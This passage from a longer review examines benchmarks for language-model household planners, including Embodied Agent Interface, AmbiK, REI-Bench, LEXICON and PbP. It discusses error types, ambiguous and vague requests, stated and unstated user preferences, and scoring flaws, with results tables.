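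The mix of errors was different in VirtualHome. Llama 3 70B hallucinated in 14.1% of its plans and missed a step in 9.2%, while the figures for Claude 3 Opus were 17.0% and 12.8%. Even o1-preview, which was far ahead in BEHAVIOR, hallucinated in 11.5% of plans and broke the format in 6.6%. It reached the goal in 65.2% of VirtualHome tasks, compared with 78.4% for Mistral Large. Li and colleagues suspect that some models "overthink" these short tasks and act on irrelevant objects.

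The simulators also differ in strictness. BEHAVIOR checks that the agent holds a cleaning tool before it cleans something, while VirtualHome lets it wash without one. A plan that omits the sponge has a missing-step error in BEHAVIOR but runs normally in VirtualHome. A lower count of missing-step errors in VirtualHome is therefore weak evidence that the planner omitted fewer steps.

Additional steps were the most frequent error in only some of the paper's results, although its text describes them as the most frequent. They were the most frequent in subgoal decomposition in VirtualHome, where 24.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's plans had additional steps and 2.7% had missing steps. Some of those goals were already met at the start, and the models planned for them anyway. In BEHAVIOR, missing steps were far more common. Additional steps seem to do little harm, since 92.0% of the same VirtualHome plans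 ran to the end, including some with additional steps.

Some plans run but miss the goal, as nine of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did in BEHAVIOR. In one example from subgoal decomposition, three sheets of plywood must end up next to each other. The plan puts the first sheet next to the second, then moves the second to the third. Every precondition is met, but moving the second sheet undoes the first step.

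GPT-4o's success rate at action sequencing in BEHAVIOR rose from 47% to 59% when it could revise its plans after feedback about its errors.

### Does the model know the preconditions?

A missing step could mean that the model hasn't learned a rule or that it failed to apply one it has learned. Transition modelling tests separately whether the model has learned the rule. The model receives an action's name, such as "soak", and has to write the action's definition in PDDL. The correct definition of "soak" requires the agent to hold the object next to a sink with the tap on, and the effect is that the object is soaked. The benchmark scores preconditions and effects with F1, as it does goals.

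In this module, the benchmark does count invented requirements. It scores a precondition that the model leaves out as a false negative and one that the model adds without reason as a false positive. For example, one model required an object to be "wearable", a property that the simulator doesn't have.

Li and colleagues found that the models tended to err in opposite directions for object states and spatial relations:

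| | In preconditions | In effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object states, such as "the door is open" | Too few | Too many |
| Spatial relations, such as "the juice is in the fridge" | Too many | Too few |

For "take out the juice", this pattern might produce a definition that omits the condition that the door must be open but requires the robot to be next to the counter as well as the fridge. The listed effects might wrongly include the door being shut and omit the juice leaving the fridge. Planning software using this definition would send the robot to a closed door, and would afterwards still list the juice as inside.

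A second score hides such errors. The model gets credit if planning software can use its definitions to find any plan that reaches the goal. In VirtualHome, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest, at 91.9%, although its definitions had an F1 of only 34.1%. Leaving out preconditions can make a plan easier to find, because the software has fewer conditions to meet.

Two errors in GPT-4o's definitions of "plug in" and "switch on" cancelled out. The simulator lets an agent plug in even devices that have a switch but no plug, which GPT-4o's "plug in" didn't cover. Its "switch on" didn't require the device to be plugged in, so the first error had no effect. When Li and colleagues combined GPT-4o's "plug in" with the correct "switch on", the software found no plan.

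### The three error types in VerifyLLM

*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) uses a shorter list of errors: missing prerequisites, redundant actions and position errors. These correspond roughly to missing steps, additional steps and wrong order. A language model checks the finished plan before the robot moves. It looks at each action alongside its neighbours and can keep, move or remove the action, or add a missing one. In the paper's example, a plan for making tea includes pouring the tea twice but omits the step of adding tea.

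The error counts come from comparing each plan with a single reference plan. In tests of five small models on 71 household instructions, order errors were the most common, at about 14 to 18 per plan, compared with about 10 missing actions and 8 to 10 extra ones. But the order count goes up for every position where the two plans differ, so one missing action can add several order errors. Suppose the reference is "heat water, prepare cup, add tea bag, pour water, serve" and the planner leaves out only the first step. Every later action moves up one place, so the plan is counted as having one missing action and four order errors, although the remaining actions are in the right order.

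The Embodied Agent Interface avoids this by running the plan, so it doesn't count a different route to the same goal as an error. The finding in *VerifyLLM* that order errors are the most common therefore doesn't contradict the finding in BEHAVIOR that missing steps are.

The checker reduced order errors much more than missing actions. With a Claude model as the checker, order errors fell from 16.48 to 9.47 per plan, while missing actions fell only from 10.28 to 10.17. Grigorev and colleagues also translate each request into linear temporal logic to guide the checker, but this contributed little, since plans had 9.80 order errors without the translation.

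### Results since 2024

The models in the 2024 tests are now old, so their scores are best treated as historical, but newer general models did not immediately do better. In *ReCAPA* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 reached the goal in 68% of BEHAVIOR's action-sequencing tasks, compared with 81% for o1-preview.

Training on the benchmark's own rules made a much bigger difference. In 2025, 58 teams entered a competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, with a hidden test of 4,745 instructions. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025 Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents Challenge*, compare the winning team, AxisTilted2, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no special training:

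| Module and score (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, VirtualHome | Winner, VirtualHome | Gemini 2.5 Pro, BEHAVIOR | Winner, BEHAVIOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal interpretation, F1 | 37.8 | 65.4 | 85.4 | 99.6 |
| Subgoal decomposition, success | 71.3 | 78.7 | 59.0 | 97.0 |
| Action sequencing, success | 67.6 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 98.0 |
| Transition modelling, F1 | 45.1 | 100.0 | 58.1 | 100.0 |

The winners had a language model such as GPT-5-mini write an answer, ran the benchmark's scoring program on it, and returned any errors to the model for another try, up to eight times. They then trained smaller models on the corrected answers. For BEHAVIOR, a very small language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was enough.

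Such a small model is unlikely to understand kitchens better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it had learned the simulator's rules, including which preconditions the program checks. Bao and colleagues similarly attribute many failures of large models to a "human-simulator mismatch". A person who says "put the milk in the fridge" doesn't mention opening the door or freeing a hand, but a simulator requires both steps. The second-placed team, SingaX, improved its results without training by turning past errors into prompt rules, such as one to open closed containers before using them.

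So the models probably missed many steps in 2024 because nobody had stated rules that they could have followed. A robot maker can supply such rules for a known set of skills, but learning BEHAVIOR's 30 actions does not teach a planner the actions of another robot.

Goal interpretation in VirtualHome remained the hardest part, with a best F1 of 65.4%. Some of the difficulty lies in the wording. The third-placed team, CtrlAct, pointed out that "wash clothes" can describe the activity alone, without meaning that the clothes end up clean. In November 2026, Lei and Liang found that when a model wrote several versions of a goal, the one selected was sometimes worse than another, so they trained the model to rank its own versions.

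The organisers scheduled another round, the *EAI Challenge @ CVPR 2026*, at a computer-vision conference. In the 2025 competition, planners still read the scene as text, and every valid step succeeded. Bao and colleagues want future versions to use camera images and to let objects slip and doors jam.

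## AmbiK and REI-Bench: preferences left open or worded vaguely

Instructions in the Embodied Agent Interface tend to specify the result, but people at home are often less exact. They leave a detail open, refer to things as "it" or "that one", or add a condition that the planner later drops. The robot may then carry out every step of its plan and still do something the person didn't want.

### A choice left to the person's taste

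The request "Fill the food storage container with honey" is ambiguous if the kitchen has both a glass container and a plastic one, because only the person knows which is right. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,000 ambiguous kitchen requests and pairs each with a clear version. For the honey request, the clear version names the glass container.

Both versions have the same list of objects, about 23 on average, and differ by only a few words. If a planner asks a question about the first version but carries out the second without asking, the likely reason is that the first lacks the word "glass". With unpaired requests, the planner might have asked because one kitchen was more crowded or one task was longer. The pairs also reveal when a planner asks about everything, which would earn a perfect score on a test with only ambiguous requests.

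Ivanova and colleagues sort the pairs by the knowledge that settles the choice:

| Type | Share of pairs | Example | Good response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human preferences | 42% | Store honey in "the food storage container", with a glass and a plastic one available | Ask |
| Common sense | 42.5% | Crack "two eggs" into the blender, with chicken and goose eggs available | Usually use the chicken eggs without asking |
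| Safety | 15.5% | "Heat up some water" for tea, with a kettle and several pans available | Usually use the kettle without asking |

Some cases are hard to sort, such as whether to wash the vegetables for a salad. The annotators had to imagine that a stranger had made the request and decide whether they would ask that person about it. Most people wouldn't ask about washing vegetables, so it doesn't count as a preference, and anyone who wants them unwashed has to say so.

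AmbiK tests five ways of deciding when to ask. In KnowNo, LAP and LofreeCP, the language model proposes several next steps, the method discards the unlikely ones, and the robot asks if more than one remains. KnowNo uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the options. LAP multiplies them by a feasibility score, much as SayCan does, and LofreeCP samples many answers from the model to see which recur. In Binary, the model proposes one step and labels it certain or uncertain, while the fifth method never asks.

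These are some of the results, as the percentage of requests that led to a question:

| Method | Language model | Clear requests | Preference requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KnowNo | GPT-4 | 0 | 0 |
| KnowNo | Llama 3 8B | 52 | 50 |
| LAP | GPT-4 | 0 | 0 |
| LAP | Llama 3 8B | 8 | 8 |
| LofreeCP | GPT-3.5 | 34 | 24 |
| LofreeCP | GPT-4 | 22 | 18 |
| LofreeCP | Llama 2 7B | 100 | 99 |
| LofreeCP | Llama 3 8B | 75 | 77 |
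| Binary | All models tested | 0 | 0 |

An ideal planner would never ask about the clear requests (0 in the first column of percentages) and would always ask about the preference requests (100 in the second). None of these planners came close, and GPT-3.5 with LofreeCP asked about the clear requests more often than the preference ones. KnowNo with Llama 3 asked about roughly half of each, so its questions had little to do with the ambiguity.

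Guessing instead of asking made the proposed steps less accurate. With Binary and GPT-4, the steps contained 69% of the keywords that identify the intended action when the request was clear, but only 33% when it depended on a preference.

The exact figures need some caution because two of the paper's measures conflict. On one measure, KnowNo with GPT-3.5 kept more options for the ambiguous version than for the unambiguous one in 27% of pairs. Keeping more than one option should trigger a question, but on the other measure this combination never asked. The language models are also old, so the results are weak evidence of how often a 2026 planner would ask.

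### "Put a heated one in the sink"

Sometimes a request leaves out a detail that the person gave earlier. In one dialogue from *REI-Bench*, by Jiang, Zhou and Yang (2025), a person plans to make a baked potato, chats about butter and herbs, and then asks the robot to put "a heated one" in the sink. A human listener would know that "one" means the potato, but in the paper's illustration the planner picks a plate.

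Jiang and colleagues started from ALFRED, a collection of simulated household tasks, and had a language model add a conversation before each request. They then varied the wording in three ways:

- *Explicit*: the person names the objects throughout.
- *Mixed*: the conversation names them, but the final request uses words such as "it" or "the heated one".
- *Implicit*: vague words replace every name except the first mention in the conversation.

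They also prepared three versions of the conversation. The standard version contains all the relevant information. The noised version adds a person or brand whose name resembles an object, such as a Mrs. Rose in a house with a rose. The short version includes this distraction and leaves out some useful phrases. Combining the wordings and conversations gives nine levels of vagueness and 2,700 examples, of which they used 1,000 for testing.

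These are the success rates, in per cent, for a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, working within SayCan:

| Wording | Standard conversation | Noised conversation | Short conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit | 46.9 | 45.2 | 50.3 |
| Mixed | 30.1 | 29.7 | 28.8 |
| Implicit | 22.1 | 21.2 | 20.8 |

Changing the wording from explicit to implicit lowered scores by between 24 and 30 percentage points, while the distractions lowered them by less than two points at any level.

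Conversation alone also made the task harder. The same planner succeeded in 57.7% of tasks when it received an explicit request with no conversation before it. That is still low, given that Jiang and colleagues had kept only tasks that this planner had already completed from the original wording. Something other than vagueness must explain those failures, perhaps the rewriting of the requests or variation between runs. The "SayCan" here also differs from the 2022 system, because a language model judges feasibility instead of the learned value function.

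REI-Bench divides failures into those where the planner missed the intended object and those where it found the object but couldn't finish the task. In the standard conversation, the first kind rose from 22.6% of tasks with explicit wording to 53.9% with implicit wording. The second kind fell from 30.5% to 24.0%, but this doesn't show that planning improved, because a task that fails on the wrong object can't also count as the second kind.

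### Rewriting the request first

When Jiang and colleagues prompted a model to work out what a vague phrase meant, it could often do so, although it had failed while writing a plan. Their remedy, task-oriented context cognition, therefore splits the job in two. The model first rewrites the request in a short, clear form, such as "put a heated potato in the sink", and then plans from the new version. This table compares it with two other inputs for Llama 3.1 8B, using the standard conversation:

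| Input to the planner | Explicit | Mixed | Implicit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation and request | 46.9% | 30.1% | 22.1% |
| Request only | 57.7% | 13.1% | 9.4% |
| Rewritten request | 59.0% | 33.6% | 29.3% |

Rewriting produced the biggest gain, 12.1 points, where the wording was already explicit. Deleting the conversation worked almost as well there, so rewriting seems to have helped mainly by removing chatter. Where the request was vague, the planner needed the conversation, and rewriting added 3.5 to 7.2 points.

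Finding the right object doesn't guarantee a good plan. With mixed wording and the short conversation, rewriting cut wrong-object failures from 45.4% to 22.8% of tasks, but other failures rose, so the success rate improved by only 1.6 percentage points. Rewriting lowered the success rate of DeepSeekMath, a mathematics model that followed instructions poorly.

A vague phrase can refer to a habit as well as to an object. In an example from *Revisiting ALFRED* (Jang, 2025), a person explains that the household usually puts cloths in the bathtub basin, then asks the robot to put the cloth in "the usual spot". GPT-4o succeeded in 75.2% of tasks with direct commands, 58.7% when it had to use an explanation like this one, and 19.2% when Jang removed the explanation. Without the explanation, a sensible robot would ask what the person meant, but the test required a complete plan immediately, so GPT-4o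 could succeed only by guessing.

Jang also found that, in one set of 820 original ALFRED commands, 176 named the wrong object, such as a potato when the correct action used an egg. This is probably a smaller problem for REI-Bench, because its team discarded failed tasks, and a planner that followed a wrong command would usually have failed.

### When any cup will do

Some open choices don't matter. If a cupboard holds four identical white cups, asking which one to use would only annoy the user. Ivanova and colleagues try to exclude such cases by calling a request ambiguous only if a wrong choice may have undesirable consequences.

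AmbiK's examples don't always meet that standard. One request is for coffee in "a mug" when the kitchen has a ceramic mug and a glass one, and the only correct response is to ask, though plenty of people would be happy with either. Every ambiguous task in AmbiK has a single intended answer, so the dataset can't include requests such as "Bring me something sweet", which several foods could satisfy. A planner that always asks about preferences would therefore do better on this test than in a real kitchen.

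AmbiK also treats each request as the first the robot has received. This makes the comparison fair, but a robot that has made someone's coffee for a year should know which mug they like. It might have learned this by watching them, as in the PbP benchmark, or it might decide whether to ask by weighing how bad a mistake would be against how much the question would bother them, as CATWAY does.

REI-Bench handles identical objects better because its tasks come from ALFRED, which defines them by the class of object. If the task is to move a cup, any cup meets the goal. Problems arise when a vague phrase covers more than one class. In one dialogue, the person usually likes blue ink but says that any pen will do. The implicit version changes "pen" to "writing instrument" and says that "anything will do". A pencil would now satisfy the person, but the goal from the original task still requires a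 pen, so a robot that picked up a pencil would fail.

### A stated condition that the plan loses

A person can also state a requirement plainly and still not get it. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, added one sentence to each of a set of standard planning problems. In one of them, a red block sits on a blue block, a yellow block is next to them, and the robot has to reverse the stack. The shortest plan has four steps:

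1. Lift the red block off the blue one.
2. Put the red block on the table.
3. Pick up the blue block.
4. Stack it on the red one.

The extra sentence requires the robot to move the yellow block immediately after moving the red one. The robot therefore has to pick up the yellow block and put it down between steps 2 and 3, which makes six steps. A planner that omits the condition will write the original four steps, all of which will run.

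Huang and colleagues tested 100 problems with blocks and 100 in which an agent searches a house for a coin. Adding one sentence often halved the share of correct plans. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model, lost around 30%. The drop was steeper in harder versions. With 50 blocks, the better DeepSeek models lost more than half their performance.

Translating the problem into a formal language and leaving the search to planning software didn't prevent the drop. PDDL3, the extension that Gerevini and Long designed for constraints and preferences, consistently did worse than ordinary PDDL. The models made more syntax errors in it, probably because their training data contained fewer examples of it.

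These results don't show how often a model ignored the new condition. Some incorrect plans violated it, but others broke an action's preconditions, and some were for problems that the condition had made impossible to solve. A condition can also make the shortest plan longer, as it does with the blocks, and longer plans give a model more chances to go wrong. A fairer comparison would include unconstrained problems that need equally long plans.

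*LEXICON*, by Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues (2025), tests conditions that apply over a whole plan, such as "always", "at some point" or "after". Its software finds the shortest plan for a problem and then adds conditions that rule that plan out. In the household problems, these conditions can ban certain utensils or require one job before another.

Performance fell sharply as the number of conditions increased. On the block problems, OpenAI's o3 found the shortest valid plan in 76% of cases with one condition, 30% with three, 26% with five, 10% with seven and none with ten. A plan that meets every condition but takes one extra step counts as a failure, though a person with a robot at home would usually accept it.

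One problem shows how different the errors behind such scores can be. An agent has to reach a red ball in a set of rooms, but must keep the green door locked and move a purple box to the top-right room. Three models failed in three ways:

- o3 tried to pick up the box without first facing it, which is a missed precondition.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to put the box down while facing a door, where there was no free space. Mantenoglou and colleagues suspect that it had imagined a different state or lost track of the real one.
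- DeepSeek R1 ignored the requirement to move the box.

All three plans count as invalid, but only R1's left out something the user asked for. Reminding the planner of the user's wishes might repair that plan, but would help little with the other two.

### "No cola" and "I'd rather not"

The opening cola request has a negation and a mild tone, and these experiments barely test either. SayCan reports trouble with negation but includes it in only one of 101 instructions. Huang and colleagues leave negated conditions to future work. LexiCon includes prohibitions, but the green-door example is worded positively, saying that the door is locked in every state, so the model doesn't have to interpret the word "not".

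*Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026) reports the closest measurement, though it tested a vision-language-action model, π0.5, which turns camera images and words into movements without writing a plan. After training on affirmative commands, π0.5 succeeded in 92.77% of affirmative tasks and 2.60% of negated ones. Choosing at random between a forbidden object and an allowed one would succeed about half the time, so this low score suggests that the model often chose the forbidden object.

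Training largely fixed the problem. With negated examples added, the model succeeded in 88.60% of negated tasks, and a method that used only affirmative demonstrations in the last stage of training reached 88.45%. But the 2.60% comes from a model that was trained only on affirmative commands and turns commands directly into movements, so it is a poor guide to how often a language-model planner would bring the cola.

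None of these experiments measures whether a planner can tell "I'd rather not have cola" from "no cola". Some conditions are worded mildly, such as one from Huang and colleagues that begins "You'd like to have", but a plan that doesn't meet them still fails.

AmbiK's paired design could be adapted for this. A researcher could give a planner both sentences in a kitchen with cola and juice, and again in a kitchen with only cola. The right responses to the two sentences differ only in the second kitchen, so a planner that responds to both in the same way there has failed to distinguish them.

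### What people leave out of their instructions

Interpreting a request better can't recover a preference that the person never stated. In *Distill*, Li and Porfirio (2026) studied this gap with 61 people who gave instructions to an imaginary hospital robot. Each person wrote a request and then built a list of steps. Software removed any step that other steps already implied, and the person could restore it. Finally, participants marked whether they cared about each action or only its result, and which steps could happen in any order.

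About half of the participants received a fixed task, in which a patient had to get ibuprofen and a doctor had to get an X-ray file, in no particular order. The others chose their own. Words such as "then" and "next" appeared in 76.7% of requests for the fixed task but in 22.6% of requests for self-chosen tasks. The requests for self-chosen tasks therefore gave a planner little indication of whether the order mattered.

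Participants' wording matched the order they later specified for 24 of the 28 people given a fixed task, but for only 13 of the 30 who chose their own. Li and Porfirio count matches generously, since one "then" anywhere in the request is enough if the person also put any two steps in a fixed order. Eight of the 30 used no words about order or grouping, which partly explains the low figure. Of the other 22, 13 matched (59%). The researchers ran the two versions one after the other instead of assigning people at random, so the cause of the difference is uncertain.

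People also included details they didn't care about. In Li and Porfirio's example, a nurse tells the robot to collect medication, go to room 1201 and give it to the patient. If the robot meets the patient in the corridor and follows the request literally, it goes to the empty room and back. The nurse mentioned the room only because that was where the patient was supposed to be.

Removing such details automatically can also discard steps that people want. Among people who chose their own task, the software cut the average list from 5.9 steps to 3.1, but 40% of them restored at least one step. One participant with the fixed task said that "the procedure is more important than the end result for me". A test that checks only whether the patient ends up with the ibuprofen would count a plan as correct even if it ignored this participant's procedure.

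## The PbP benchmark: preferences shown in behaviour but never stated

People rarely mention habits they take for granted. Someone who always washes an apple before cutting it will ask a robot to "prepare an apple" and expect a washed one. A robot that has watched this person in the kitchen could work out the habit if its planner can separate it from everything else in the recording.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) test this in *Inferring the Unspoken* with a benchmark called Preference-based Planning (PbP). They first posted the paper in February 2025, and the current version has results for newer models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

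PbP has 5,000 test cases. Each starts with three demonstrations of a simulated person doing chores in a simulated home, then gives the planner a vague instruction in a new scene. Some models receive the demonstrations as first-person video, while others receive them as text that lists every action and object. The planner is not told which preference matters, and one demonstration can show several.

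The 290 preferences fall into three levels:

| Level | Preferences | What the preference settles | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action | 75 | How to do one action | Fill the cup halfway, not completely |
| Option | 135 | How to treat a kind of object, or where to put it | Store perishable food in the fridge |
| Sequence | 80 | The order of several jobs | Clean surfaces before placing items on them |

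The main experiments use only the option and sequence levels.

### Fruit on the bed

In one episode, the person moves these objects:

| Demonstration | Objects and where they go |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Orange to the bed, apple to the bed, DVD to the table |
| 2 | Banana to the bed, club sandwich to the countertop, orange to the bed |
| 3 | Pen to the table, strawberry to the bed, textbook to the bookshelf |

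After the first demonstration, the rule could be "food goes on the bed". The sandwich rules that out, and "fruit goes on the bed" fits all three demonstrations. The new scene contains a grape, a pencil and a banana, so a correct plan has eight steps: go to the grape, pick it up, take it to the bed, put it down, and do the same with the banana.

PbP scores a plan by its edit distance from a reference plan, which is the smallest number of steps that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. With the eight-step plan as the reference, the answers that the paper prints from four older models score as follows:

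| Model | What its plan does | Edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | Puts the grape and the banana on the bed | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Puts all three objects on the bed | 4 |
| GPT-4V | Puts only the grape on the bed | 4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Takes the grape to the bed without picking it up, then picks up the pencil and the banana | 5 |

Llama 3 and GPT-4V get the same score for opposite mistakes. The score also doesn't show why Llama 3 moved the pencil. The model may have inferred that everything belongs on the bed, or it may have inferred the right rule and produced a plan that didn't follow it.

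The right place for the pencil is debatable. Xu and colleagues write that it should ideally go on the table, like the pen, but they also call GPT-4.1's plan accurate, even though that plan leaves the pencil where it is.

### Three tests for two kinds of mistake

To find out which mistake a model made, PbP tests it in three ways:

- *Name the preference.* The model sees the demonstrations, the instruction and the new scene, and picks the relevant preference from a list of all the possible ones.
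- *Plan from a given preference.* The model receives the correct preference and writes the plan.
- *Do both at once.* The model goes straight from the demonstrations to a plan, and the prompt doesn't mention preferences.

PbP also has a two-stage version, in which the model predicts the preference and then plans from its own prediction. If Llama 3 predicts "everything on the bed", it has misread the user, but if it predicts the fruit rule and still moves the pencil, the error is in the planning.

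These are the average edit distances. The reference plans average 15.8 steps at the option level and 35.9 at the sequence level:

| Model and input | Option: both at once | Option: two-stage | Option: preference given | Sequence: both at once | Sequence: two-stage | Sequence: preference given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video | 8.72 | 4.28 | 0.16 | 24.51 | 12.57 | 10.24 |
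| EILEV, video | 12.88 | 12.89 | 11.18 | 33.10 | 33.03 | 26.57 |
| GPT-5.5, text | 6.07 | 2.41 | 0.14 | 21.92 | 12.48 | 9.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, text | 6.72 | 2.56 | 0.16 | 21.47 | 13.84 | 9.17 |

Comparing the two-stage version with the version given the correct preference is the cleanest test, because only the preference differs in the planning prompt. At the option level, the correct preference cuts Gemini's distance from 4.28 to 0.16, so nearly all of its error in the two-stage version came from misreading the user. EILEV, a small model trained on first-person video, still needs 11.18 edits with the correct preference, so it can't plan these tasks well and better information about the user would help it little.

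Xu and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is working out the preference, not planning. That fits the strong models' results at the option level, but it fits less well at the sequence level, where Gemini's distance falls only from 12.57 to 10.24 once it has the correct preference. About four-fifths of the error remains. Some of that may be harmless, since a long task can have several good plans and the score compares each answer with only one reference.

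A conventional success rate would not have shown most of this. In a separate check, every language model did what the instruction literally asked more than 95% of the time.

### How often the models name the right preference

This table gives the percentage of preferences that each model named correctly, with the three demonstrations and without them:

| Model and input | Option, with | Option, without | Sequence, with | Sequence, without |
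| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video | 63.3 | 31.9 | 52.1 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.5, text | 92.5 | 82.0 | 78.0 | 18.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, text | 89.9 | 82.5 | 76.9 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, text | 73.0 | 39.5 | 67.2 | 6.3 |

GPT-5.5 named 82% of the option-level preferences without seeing any demonstrations of the user's behaviour. Most of these preferences must therefore be guessable from common sense or from the instruction and the objects in the scene. Sequence-level preferences are a better test of learning from behaviour, because demonstrations raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on them by 59 percentage points.

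The models that read text did much better than those that watched video, and Xu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of turning images into a rule. That is plausible, but they ran no model on both kinds of input, so differences between the models could also have contributed to the gap. Gemini, which received one frame per second, often left out the brief washing step after watching someone wash fruit before cutting it.

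Gemini also did better when the test used the same room and objects as the demonstrations, naming 68.2% of the sequence-level preferences, compared with 52.1% in a new scene. The gap was smaller for GPT-5.5, which named 86.9% in the same scene and 78.0% in a new one.

All these figures would probably be lower in a home, where nobody gives the robot a list of possible preferences or picks out the three relevant recordings.

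### Putting the preference into words

Naming the preference before planning roughly halved the edit distance for the strongest models. One possible reason is that a written rule such as "wash fruit before cutting" is easier to apply throughout a long plan than a few seconds of video. But the two-stage prompt also includes the information that a preference exists, which the single-stage prompt does not.

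To separate these effects, Xu and colleagues added a version in which the model had to work out the preference silently and write only the plan. At the option level, this cut Gemini's distance from 8.72 to 4.56, and writing the preference down cut it only slightly further, to 4.28. At the sequence level, the distance fell from 24.51 to 15.73 when the model worked out the preference silently, and to 12.10 when it wrote the preference down (12.57 in the main results). Most of the gain therefore came from telling the model to look for a preference, and writing it down helped mainly with long sequences. For Llama 3 at the option level, writing the preference down was slightly worse than working it out silently (9.67 against 9.24).

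Some of the two-stage version's advantage could come from another difference in the prompts. As printed in the paper's appendix, the prompt for naming the preference lists all the possible ones, but the prompt for doing both at once doesn't.

### APRICOT: asking when several preferences fit

Demonstrations can fit several explanations, and watching more of them may not show which is right. *APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system that asked the user in such cases. It put groceries into a fridge according to preferences such as "fruit on the left side of the top shelf".

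APRICOT started from two demonstrations. A language model proposed five preferences that fitted both, and the system treated them as equally likely. It made a plan for each one, then had a language model write yes-or-no questions about the differences between them. It chose the question whose answer should remove the most uncertainty.

Suppose two of the five candidates imply "yes" to one question, but only one implies "yes" to another. The first question is better because its answer always leaves two or three candidates, while the second usually leaves four. The five candidates start with 2.32 bits of uncertainty. If the answers are reliable, the first question removes 0.97 bits on average and the second removes 0.72. After each answer, APRICOT updated the probabilities of the candidates.

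The robot stopped asking once some plan had a low enough expected loss, with the threshold set at 0.07. For example, a plan might be perfect under four of the five candidates but put two of six groceries in the wrong place under the fifth. Its expected loss would be 1/5 × 2/6, or about 0.067, so the robot would go ahead. With three groceries in the wrong place, the loss would be 0.1 and the robot would ask.

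In 100 simulated cases, APRICOT found the right preference 58% of the time and asked 2.15 questions on average. A version that only summarised the demonstrations managed 35%. Wang and colleagues also sorted the 42 failures by cause. They give percentages, which correspond to these numbers of cases:

| Cause | Failures |
| --- | --- |
| The true preference was not among the candidates | 11 |
| The simulated user answered a question wrongly | 9 |
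| Categories didn't match, as when a tomato counted as a vegetable for the user and a fruit for the model | 8 |
| The system wrongly predicted how a user with a given preference would answer | 6 |
| The system misjudged how well a plan met a preference | 5 |
| The system misread a demonstration | 3 |

Asking questions can't fix the first kind of failure, because the answers only help the planner choose among its five candidates. PbP can't detect this failure, since its list always includes the correct preference. A planner could do well on PbP and still fail in a home because it never generated the correct preference.

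### Why simulated users are a weak substitute for people

The language model that played the user gave the nine wrong answers, so they are faults in the test. Had APRICOT received correct answers and succeeded in all nine cases, its accuracy would have been 67%. Wrong answers also distorted the results on how many questions to ask. For the more complex preferences, asking many questions lowered accuracy, which Wang and colleagues attribute to mistakes in the answers. Real people also make mistakes, but theirs may be different or less frequent.

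Simulated users can also make an assistant look better than it is. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative. They tended to give all the information at the start and rarely objected when the assistant made an error, and the assistant succeeded more often with them than with people. These were text conversations without robots, but a robot that learns preferences by asking questions also depends on how users give information and respond to errors.

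In another customer-service study, *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an assistant's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the user. Testing the simulator first may not catch the problem. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports that four existing sets of checks all failed to detect a simulated user that favoured one assistant, even though the favouritism changed the rankings.

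PbP avoids unreliable answers by having no conversation, but its users are artificial too. A program picks a preference and generates actions that follow from it. A real person might be less consistent, for example by putting fruit on the bed twice and then leaving a banana on the counter because the phone rang.

### When preferences change or clash with the task

A robot that stays with someone for months also has to notice when a habit changes. In *Personalizing Embodied Multimodal Large Language Model Agents over Long-term User Interactions*, Lee, Park and Lee (2026) tested simulated robots that had to use a person's earlier requests to find that person's belongings. For example, "Bring my trip to-go!" meant a backpack for one user and headphones for another.

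In the tests where such associations changed over time, GPT-5 reached the right object in 4.6% of cases without history and in 7.7% with a sample of 15 past interactions that included the relevant one. A memory that sorted past interactions by object raised this to 13.5%. Failures to find the way through the house also lowered these scores, so they don't measure misunderstanding alone.

*CarryOn* (2026), a robot assistant with a long-term memory, uses explicit rules for changes in preferences. A new preference replaces the old one, and the system doesn't save one-off requests such as "no salt this time", which it could otherwise treat as lasting preferences.

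A preference can also conflict with the task. PbP doesn't test this, because its preferences only fill in what the instruction leaves open. The nearest evidence comes from *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which tested vision-language-action models. Its prompts stated or hinted at the preferences, so the models didn't have to infer them from past behaviour.

Even without a conflict, the models often ignored the preference. Before any training on preferences, π0.5 completed every task that came with a preference about how to handle an object, such as picking up a mug by its handle, but its preference score was only 25%. This score is an average over successful runs, each of which earns 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1, so the model could have reached 25% by scoring 1/4 in every run, without fully complying in any of them.

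When the preference was incompatible with the task, a model trained on both completed the task and broke the preference in 33.3% of runs. It followed the preference but failed the task in 29.2%, and failed at both in 37.5%. The benchmark gives the task priority, so only the first outcome counts as a success. That is reasonable for a mild preference, but someone who meant the preference strictly would rather the robot stopped and asked, which the test doesn't allow.

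## HEAL: plans that use objects missing from the room

A planner can interpret a request correctly and still fail because the room lacks an object the task requires. If someone says "Put the knives in the dishwasher" in a kitchen without a dishwasher, the robot should report that there isn't one. If the planner includes the dishwasher anyway, the robot could try to press buttons that don't exist.

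*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this happens. It takes the goal-interpretation tasks from the Embodied Agent Interface and changes either the request or the list of objects in the scene so that the two no longer match. HEAL therefore scores a goal, the first stage of a plan, and no simulated robot acts on it.

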